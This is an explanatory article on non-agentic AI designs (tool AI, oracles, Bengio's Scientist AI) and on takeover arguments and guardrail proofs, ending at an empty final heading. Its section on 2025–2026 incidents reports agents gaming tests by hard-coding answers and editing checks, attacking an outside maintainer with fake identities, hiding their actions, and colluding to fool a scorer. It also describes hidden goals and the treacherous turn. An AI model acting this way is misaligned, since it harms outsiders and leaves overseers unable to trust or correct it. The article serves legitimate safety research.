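# Non-Agentic AI Designs and the Catastrophe Routes They Leave Open

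## What makes an AI system an agent, a tool, an oracle or a scientist

Non-agentic AI answers questions, makes predictions or explains data without pursuing goals of its own or acting on the world by itself. Researchers have proposed several such designs as safer alternatives to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and which leading AI companies are racing to build. The designs discussed most often are tool AI, the oracle, and Scientist AI, a more recent proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

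Non-agentic AI designs all respond to the worry that a capable enough system pursuing a goal might undermine human control. A system with a goal has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources and influence, because these help with nearly any goal. A system without goals would have no such reason, but people could still use it to cause a catastrophe. How much these designs help depends on which features of an agent they leave out, and therefore on what counts as an agent.

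### Agency by degrees

Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes learning, memory and reasoning. A system's affordances are the actions it can take, and so the effects it can have. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has almost no affordances, though patients can often communicate by moving their eyes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares machines with increasing affordances: a weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.

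Affordances are easy to underestimate. Restricting an AI system to the internet limits it very little, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Even a system in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, has some effect on the world through the people who read its output.

Goal-directedness is harder to define. In decision theory, a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the action that best serves those preferences on average. This description is too broad, because with enough ingenuity one can write a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that fits almost any behaviour, even a thermostat's. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, and could just as well have had the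 opposite preference. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing, but the rules of chess would equally allow a program that tried to lose.

Their other example is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Suppose that of every 100 medical scans that look alike, 30 show a tumour. A classifier trained with the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, does best by reporting a 30% chance of a tumour, a number determined by the data. If every tumour case is counted twice, the best report becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. The scans are the same, but the output now reflects someone's decision that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

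A language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is like the classifier with the ordinary penalty. Companies usually then make it goal-directed through instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. A prompt can also give the model a goal without any further training, because the model will continue the text roughly as a person with that goal would.

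In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the danger of escaping human control, so eliminating any one of the three would remove most of that risk. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues, including Bengio, claimed only that removing one reduces the risk substantially. The weaker claim is easier to defend because a useful system always has some affordances, if only because people read its answers. Scientist AI restricts both goal-directedness and affordances, partly for redundancy, and keeps intelligence high. Narrow AI, such as a system that only drives cars, restricts intelligence instead.

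### Taking an agent apart

We can also ask which component of a system does which job. Suppose a driver's goal is to be at the airport by six. Her car and her ability to drive it give her implementation capacity, the means to act. Her situational awareness includes knowing where she is and that the ring road is jammed. She needs planning capacity to work out a way round the jam.

In this case one person has all four parts, but they can be divided among several people. If a friend in the passenger seat has the map, the friend can do the planning while the driver drives. Companies divide the parts further. A listed firm has a goal on paper (returns for shareholders), a board that plans, and employees who do the work and tell the board what is going on.

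The four parts line up fairly well with the three properties. Goals correspond to goal-directedness, implementation capacity corresponds to affordances, and intelligence makes both situational awareness and planning capacity possible. The three properties are useful for measuring how agentic a system is, and the four parts for locating agency when it is spread across an AI model, the people using it and the scaffold between them. The scaffold is ordinary code around the model that sends it queries, passes on results and may carry out actions.

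The disputed distinction is between planning and having goals. The two seem separable in principle, since a security consultant can work out how to burgle a house without wanting to do it. In practice, training an AI system to plan well might also give it preferences about how the plans turn out, and it would then have a hidden motive for the advice it gives. Every non-agentic design depends on developers being able to prevent this or at least contain it.

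### Tool AI

A tool AI works out options and displays them to a person, who decides whether to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularized the idea in his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In it, he explained why he would not recommend the institute, a charity devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the institute took for granted that such an AI would be an agent.

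His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore it. The software's objective doesn't include getting the user to take a particular road, so deceiving the user wouldn't serve it.

Karnofsky put the general contrast in two steps:

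1. Both the tool and the agent calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D.
2. The tool then displays A, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that score well. The agent executes A.

For a route planner, P might be speed of arrival, D the map and traffic reports, and A the route. If the same calculation controls the steering of a self-driving car, the result is an agent. The tool is as intelligent as the agent, since both run the same calculation. Karnofsky considers the tool safer because a person stands between the calculation and the action, and because the program has no motive to deceive that person. The tool also treats D as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting some, and a person can decide whether to do so.

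All this assumes that programmers can separate proposing an action from executing it. Karnofsky thought they could in nearly all existing software, and he suspected, without high confidence, that the same would be true of general intelligence. Modern neural networks partly support his view. A developer can still separate the two steps by not connecting a model's output to anything. But Karnofsky pictured a display step that follows written instructions, and a chatbot's explanation comes from the same trained network as its plan. If training has rewarded explanations that people like, there is less reason to trust what the chatbot displays. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also raises a commercial doubt, arguing that agents outcompete tools.

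### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the standard reference on oracles, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A pocket calculator already counts as a superhuman oracle in a very narrow field. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and the sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range.

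This definition restricts an oracle's outputs but not its internal workings. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace summarises the book as saying that an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or a rational agent whose only available action is to answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, discuss the second kind and warn that it may have a motive to manipulate its users through its answers. Karnofsky also took oracles to be confined agents, which is why he insisted that his tool was not an oracle.

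Some doubt that a goalless oracle is possible. In an old argument that Grace reproduces, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky held that a powerful oracle needs goals just to decide how to think, because it must choose what to learn and pick a correct answer from an enormous number of wrong ones. Any good question-answerer must do this, but a search for the most accurate answer aims at accuracy, which is not yet a preference about what happens after someone reads the answer. An oracle becomes dangerous if its aim extends from accuracy to those later effects. Whether that would happen in a very capable system depends on training methods, so the definition of an oracle cannot settle it.

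### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is an oracle that comes with a commitment about its insides: it explains data and estimates probabilities without goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director, is developing it. The central part is the Predictor, which gives the probability of a statement in a given context. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the sample input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A second part, the Explainer, proposes intermediate claims for the Predictor to assess, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. (Earlier papers use other names for the parts, such as "inference machine" and "estimator" for what is now the Predictor.)

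*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that relies on the distinction between predicting agents and being one. Its Predictor could forecast that a fraudster will lie to a bank, and even what the bank will do after reading that forecast. It would not choose its answer to bring about any of these events. Bengio and colleagues hope to ensure this with a training process that never favours a model for the effects its answers would have. Any action happens outside the Predictor, in the scaffold. A guardrail, itself built on the Predictor's estimates, withholds an answer or blocks an action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. The complete system does not exist yet, and LawZero is testing components at increasing scale.

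The table lists what each design lacks and where the missing parts come from. Oracles have two rows because an oracle without goals is very different from one that is a confined agent.

| Design | Parts of agency it lacks | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Goals; implementation capacity | The user, who sets the parameter and decides whether to carry out the action on display |
| Oracle without goals | Goals; implementation capacity beyond answering | The person who asks the question and acts on the answer |
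| Oracle as confined agent | Implementation capacity beyond answering (it does have goals) | Whoever acts on the answer |
| Scientist AI | Goals; implementation capacity; awareness of its own current situation | The user, through the goal and the context of each query; the scaffold, which may carry out actions |

The middle column omits planning capacity because all of these systems can help with plans. In the account of Scientist AI in *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor forecasts their consequences. But a Predictor that can estimate how likely each of a thousand actions is to succeed has done most of the hard work of planning. If someone puts it in a scaffold with a goal and a way to act, the combined system can be an agent even though the Predictor alone is not. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule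 this out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

### Six routes to catastrophe

A route is a distinct causal path from advanced AI to catastrophe. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of people's control over their future. Six routes matter for judging non-agentic designs, and only one of them, agentic takeover, requires an AI model with its own goals.

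1. Agentic takeover: an AI system gains control against human wishes in pursuit of its own goals.
2. Steering through predictions: people react to a system's forecasts and answers, and their reactions push events somewhere harmful that nobody chose.
3. User-built agents: someone connects a non-agentic system to a goal, a way to act and a loop of observations, and the resulting agent escapes control.
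4. Misuse by outsiders: a person who can query the system, but does not run it, gets help with something like a biological weapon.
5. Seizure of power by operators: the company, government or group that runs the system and sets its rules uses it to dominate everyone else.
6. Dependence on advice: people and institutions lean on the system's answers until they can no longer check them or manage without them.

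## Which steps of the takeover argument a non-agentic design blocks

Non-agentic designs aim first of all at agentic takeover. The argument that an AI agent might seize control has four steps:

1. The agent has a goal.
2. The goal gives it reason to protect itself and gather resources.
3. It hides these aims while people can still stop it.
4. It takes control once they no longer can.

A design that blocks step 1 of the argument also prevents the later steps, but one that blocks only step 4 has no other barrier to takeover if that one fails.

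### From a harmless goal to a takeover

The goal in step 1 can be almost anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined an AI system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible rather than what is likely, but it means that developers can't count on a system acquiring decent aims just by becoming more intelligent.

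A system can also end up with a goal that nobody wrote down. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) traces the behaviour of current agents to two stages of training. The agents first learn to imitate text that people wrote to pursue their own goals. Then trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The rewards stop when training ends, but the system keeps behaving as if they were still coming.

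Step 2 rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things because those things help with nearly any goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued on these grounds that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm, and listed protecting itself and acquiring resources among the tendencies to expect. The sand-counter, for example, has reason to resist being switched off or given a new goal, such as counting shells, because either would stop it from counting sand. It also has reason to acquire more computers and robots, because they would help it count faster.

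None of this requires a fear of death or a lust for power. Bostrom compares it to filing a tax return, which people have no urge to do but do anyway to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

Instrumental convergence is only a tendency, though, and its strength depends on the goal and the situation. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends into the future. A system whose goal concerns only the answer it is giving now gains little from existing tomorrow. He also describes situations in which an agent might willingly change its goals, for instance to make a promise others can trust.

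Step 3 follows if the agent is still weaker than the people around it. Bengio and colleagues point out that such an agent would do best to hide its goals and appear cooperative until it could win, a scenario known as the treacherous turn. An agent that learned it was going to be replaced might act early, even if it would probably fail.

In step 4 the agent ends its dependence on people so that they can never switch it off. Until robots can do the physical work, it could covertly influence leaders, hack infrastructure or pay people to complete tasks. Bengio and colleagues argue that bargains between humans and AI systems, which some people hope for instead, tend to last only while neither side is sure of winning.

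### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful statement of what the argument assumes comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
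- Strategic awareness: those models represent well enough what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

His argument then runs through six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
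4. Some deployed systems will seek power and cause, between them, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He gave the first premise a probability of about 65% when GPT-3 was his example of a large language model.

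He concentrates on power-seeking because a system that seeks power will work against efforts to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. This is the main attraction of non-agentic designs, although such a system can do more harm if people give it more power.

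Carlsmith notes that a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agentic planner. He also notes that writing an excellent business plan doesn't make a system an agentic planner unless it chooses its output to promote its own objectives. Two systems could therefore produce the same plan when only one of them is an agent.

### Which premise each design denies

Tool AI and oracle designs limit the actions a system can take. Developers can check this restriction fairly easily by looking at what they have connected the system to. But it mainly affects step 4. If training has given the system a goal, the system still has reasons to protect itself and conceal that goal, and it can act on them by influencing the people who read its output.

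Suppose a laboratory asks a confined oracle whether to replace it with a newer model. The oracle can't touch the server, but if it has a goal that depends on staying in service, it can invent a serious flaw in the newer model. If the staff believe the report, they will keep the oracle running. Karnofsky assumes that a tool has no such motive, but that assumption would need evidence for a network that learned by trial and error.

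Scientist AI is also designed to have no goals. If the Predictor has no preference about what happens after it answers, it has no reason to stay in service, gather resources or fool the staff, so steps 2 to 4 never start. Goals are much harder to find or rule out than a system's connections, which an engineer can list, because a goal would be somewhere in the network's learned parameters. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on a mathematical proof about the Predictor, which holds under stated assumptions, and keep the limits on actions as a backup.

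The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different design, called comprehensive AI services, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. It consists of many specialised systems, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and time. One might design a machine part, another test it and a third order the materials. Services can act, and may even pursue an objective within their task, but the design restricts their scope and duration. A service that has information only about machine parts lacks strategic awareness, and one that finishes its task in an hour has little to gain from continuing to run afterwards.

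Carlsmith worded his definition partly in response to Drexler. He argues that an agentic planner need not plan continuously, since a system might have no objectives until someone gives it a task, and plan agentically from then on. An agentic planner can also consist of many interacting systems that don't plan agentically themselves, so services fall outside the argument only if the system they form together does too.

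| Design | What it cuts | Premise it denies | What would restore the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Actions | The system executes its own plans | Users who carry out whatever it displays |
| Oracle | Actions other than answering | The system can act on the world directly | Answers chosen for their effect on readers |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | The system chooses outputs to promote an objective | Training that leaves a hidden preference, or a scaffold that adds a goal |
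| Comprehensive AI services | Scope and duration | The system has strategic awareness and a goal that extends into the future | Services joined into one broad, long-running system |

### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

Recent misconduct by AI agents gives some idea of what these cuts would prevent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a mild case from 2025 involving Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that when the model had to write code that would pass a set of tests, it occasionally returned the expected test values directly instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests to match its code. Some users said it also hid the cheating by scattering the fixed answers across different files.

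Taking away the model's tools would have solved only half of this problem. Without access to the files, the model couldn't have altered the tests, but it could still have written the fraudulent code for a programmer to paste in. Preventing that too would have required limiting the model's goals as well as its actions, through training that didn't reward cheating.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise with seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its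 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Setup errors made some runs look impossible to solve legitimately, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

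A system with no goals and no tools could not have opened an account or submitted code, and it would have had no reason to look for another way in when the intended one failed. A system with goals but no tools is a harder case, and UK AISI's follow-up offers some evidence on it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the run from just before the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their progress and continue from the summary. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked every time. Attacks fell sharply only when the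 researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

The same model that attacked could also recognise the harm, but this gap between answers and actions is only weak support for oracles, because the model's answers were skewed too. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers routinely use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have excused the attack. An oracle with a goal could mislead its readers in the same way without using any tools.

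Anthropic (2026) found something similar in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fresh copies of the model that were shown each piece of evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that working on the task distorted the model's judgement, which gives some support for separating prediction from the pursuit of goals.

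Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the attack was a one-off result. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. These rates are hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Those newer models may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being tested.

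The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, and meant each agent to work alone. Roughly 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

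The agents also worked on hiding what they did. At least 20% of those whose records the investigators examined showed an interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% managed to make one command look like another, though only in small trials. They said they were trying to deceive the scorer, not the people running the test. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the reading, and couldn't rule out that it misled them.

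The agents showed less self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of completing the task, because the results would help the others. That fits a qualification Bostrom made in 2012, that the survival of any particular copy may not matter much to software agents because they can have exact duplicates.

Again, a system without goals or tools could not have taken part. It could not have reached the software store, and it would have had no reason to seek a passing score. Drexler's limit on duration would have helped less unless it was very short, because all these agents had bounded tasks, and the runs in Anthropic's own incidents took only 10 to 34 hours of active work.

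None of the agents was trying to take over anything. UK AISI and Anthropic both concluded that Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task. The incidents are evidence for steps 2 and 3 on a small scale. Agents acquired accounts, credentials and allies because these were useful, and some hid what they had done. Whether more capable agents would go on to step 4 remains a matter of argument.

### Adding up the routes

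Blocking takeover does not lower the total risk by as much as one might expect. If the routes to catastrophe are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance of avoiding one route, and their product is the chance of avoiding them all.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% from takeover, 3% from user-built agents, 3% from misuse by outsiders and 4% from seizure of power by operators. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other two routes for simplicity. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 81.3%, so the total risk is about 18.7%.

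If a non-agentic design blocks takeover entirely, the first factor becomes 1 and the total falls to about 9.7%. If it only halves the chance of takeover, the first factor becomes 0.95 and the total is about 14.2%. Removing a 10% risk lowers the total by only 9 percentage points, because another route would sometimes have led to catastrophe anyway.

A race between companies, or weak security everywhere, could make several routes more likely at once, so the assumption that they are independent may be wrong. The total probability would be 10% if the routes overlapped as much as possible and 20% if they never overlapped. Blocking takeover would reduce it to 4% in the first case and 10% in the second.

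The calculation is also correct only if a design changes the risk from one route and leaves the others unchanged. The takeover risk drops to zero only if non-agentic systems replace dangerous agents everywhere, since a single developer who keeps building such agents keeps the route open. A system with a reputation for safety might also attract more users, more trust and more attempts to turn it into an agent. If the takeover risk fell to zero but the other three risks doubled, to 6%, 6% and 8%, the total would be 1 − 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.92, which is again 18.7%.

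## The Scientist AI design and its formal safety case

The argument that Scientist AI's Predictor would have no hidden goals depends on how developers would train it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio and colleagues set out the training requirements and prove that, under certain assumptions, such training would very rarely produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that building honesty into an AI system only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data.

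### Turning text into evidence

Ordinary language models absorb the goals and errors of the people who wrote their training data. To keep the Predictor from doing the same, Bengio and colleagues want to rewrite the data before training, a step they call contextualization. It sorts every record into factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. A communication act records only that somebody said something, along with the source, place and date.

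The Flat Earth Society, for example, has a web page stating that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². Contextualization would turn this into a record that the society made the claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false. Most text, including tweets and even claims in scientific papers, would become communication acts, as Bengio explained in the 2025 conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

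The Predictor then has to explain these records rather than imitate them. Whenever someone claimed X, it must consider the possibility that X is true, along with other explanations, such as that the speaker was mistaken or was trying to sell something.

Suppose a new drug has a 30% chance of working (the numbers here are invented). Its manufacturer has a 95% chance of advertising it as effective if it works and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Given the advertisement, the probability that the drug works is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.630), or about 31%, barely more than before. Now suppose the same claim comes from an independent trial, which has an 80% chance of reporting that the drug is effective if it works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The probability rises to 0.240 / (0.240 + 0.035), or about 87%.

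Contextualization also lets users choose, for example, whether to ask if the drug works or if a doctor would say that it works. A chatbot trained on what people write and approve of tends to conflate the two questions.

The Predictor might not learn the ordinary meaning of "the drug works", because developers can label only a few such statements as true or false. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, though they treat this as an assumption to test. They reason that a single fact about the drug can explain trial results, prescriptions and patients' complaints in many languages. If the Predictor gave the sentence some other meaning, it would need a separate explanation for each of these. When someone at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this assumption. He had arguments that the meanings wouldn't drift, but couldn't completely rule out that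 they would.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor's output is written Q(y | x), the estimated probability of statement y in context x. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The prior P₀ gives every candidate theory of the world some probability before any data come in, and favours theories with shorter descriptions. Dₙ is the set of n contextualized records. The drug calculation was a tiny example of the same procedure, but the full posterior covers every statement expressible in language, mathematics or code. No computer could calculate it exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The training loss measures how far the network is from its target, and is zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every query.

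Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend on the data and the prior, not on what happens after someone reads them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin or misleading. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which would make it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers.

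For a quick estimate, the network answers directly. For a harder question, the Predictor gives a probability to each of the Explainer's intermediate statements, and the system averages over the possibilities. People can read and dispute these steps. In an example from *AI Safety*, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates whether this will interrupt an essential service. The Explainer might suggest that the patch restarts a database. If a restart is 40% likely, and an interruption is 50% likely with a restart and 5% likely without one, the probability of an interruption is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%.

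The paper also argues that, with enough computation, the Predictor would be overconfident on vanishingly few queries, meaning ones where it is nearly certain and the posterior is not. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users actually ask. In his talk, Bengio described the result as one-sided, in that the system may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but people can trust its confident answers.

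We can rarely be certain that future harm will or won't occur, so he suggests asking instead, for example, whether its probability lies between 0.90 and 0.95. The data and the prior determine the answer to that question.

### How the guardrail decides

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H is if it releases the answer, and how likely H is if it doesn't. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer if

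log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people set in advance.

Suppose the chance of H is 0.1% without the answer, and α is 0.5. If the answer would raise that chance to 0.3%, the log-odds increase by about 1.1 and the guardrail withholds it. If the answer would raise the chance only to 0.12%, the log-odds increase by about 0.18 and the guardrail releases it. The larger change triples the risk, although both look negligible as plain probabilities.

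People also have to define H, which gives considerable power to whoever does it. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on the truth about morality, so people could not rely on it to choose the definition.

The comparison assumes that silence is safe. If a doctor urgently needs the antidote to a poison, withholding the answer could kill the patient. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a safe default.

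Bengio and another group of colleagues had proposed a more cautious guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). According to an unpublished commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, it uses the prediction of whichever theory predicts the most harm among those still plausible given the data.

Suppose three theories about a new chemical have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and they put the chance of a deadly leak at 0.1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average is about 3.6%, so a guardrail that applied a 5% limit to the average would allow the experiment. The cautious guardrail would use the 60% figure and block it, provided the third theory counted as plausible.

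The 2024 paper proves that, with high probability, the true risk never exceeds this cautious estimate as long as the true theory is among the candidates. But a far-fetched theory can then block a harmless action. The 2026 guardrail instead uses the Predictor's averaged estimates, with a low α to make it cautious. It also needs a correct theory among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues defend that assumption by allowing theories of any length in words, mathematics or code.

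### Consequence invariance and the random walk

The guardrail would be useless if the Predictor had learned in training to underestimate harm. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence invariance, their rule that training must never favour a model for the effects of its answers. Developers may penalise the Predictor for misjudging the chance of a bank run, but not for causing one. They also can't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that might favour a version that made events easier to predict. They can still add the observed effects of an answer to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records.

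Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to explain why accuracy alone would not be enough. A counter starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. Before each step, the Predictor publishes a probability that the counter will move right. The real probability then becomes the published value, but never goes below 25% or above 75%.

Any forecast between those limits is therefore perfectly accurate. A Predictor with the goal of keeping the counter near +5 could steer it there without making an inaccurate forecast, by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

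Consequence invariance rules this out through symmetry. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so every future has an equally likely mirror image, and a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two alike. Its forecast of a move right from position z must equal its forecast of a move left from −z. If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast of a move right exceeds 50%, then

b(−z) = −b(z)

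At 0 the forecast must be exactly 50%. If b is 0.25 at +3, it must be −0.25 at −3, so the Predictor would push the counter right from +3 and left from −3. It therefore can't keep the counter near +5, because that would require pushing right from both positions, with b at 0.25 in each.

The protection doesn't cover every target. A Predictor could keep the counter near 0 by forecasting 25% at every positive position and 75% at every negative one, because 0 is its own mirror image. It could also drive the counter away from 0, as long as it pushed equally hard on both sides. The protection is better in a variant where the counter moves around a ring from a random starting point. No position is special there, so the Predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

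Real events rarely have such neat counterparts. A bank run and an ordinary day at the bank aren't symmetrical, and the data will usually make one of them more likely. The protection depends on how many equally likely alternatives an event has and whether the Predictor's language can describe them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

The safety case requires that only the training process be consequence-invariant. A finished Predictor with lopsided errors can still violate the condition, so the safety case also needs an argument that training won't produce a harmful Predictor by accident.

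### The theorem

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The threshold α applies to each answer, while A_safe applies to the whole period of use. Training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting parameters and the order of the data, so one can ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor. The theorem gives an upper limit:

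Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms rely on sorting Predictors into loss bands, each of which contains all the Predictors with roughly the same training loss.

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

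The proof sorts all the Predictors that training might have produced by a given step into bands. By definition, the dangerous fraction of each band was at most R_shell before training, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad. The dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem essentially just multiplies the two terms, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small.

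In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the board game Go to explain the case for a small R_shell. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a game takes 100 moves, a player who chooses at random will find a winning sequence with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio proposes the logarithm of such a probability as a measure of agency, about 664 bits in this example. A harm that people are trying to prevent should likewise require a long series of well-chosen errors, and very few Predictors would make them all by chance.

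Go also shows why C_bad matters. Programs learn to win at Go despite those odds because training rewards them for winning, so the equivalent of C_bad for that kind of training is enormous. Consequence-invariant training does not reward harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only if their errors happened to correlate with something that training favours.

### Ten thousand errors, or one

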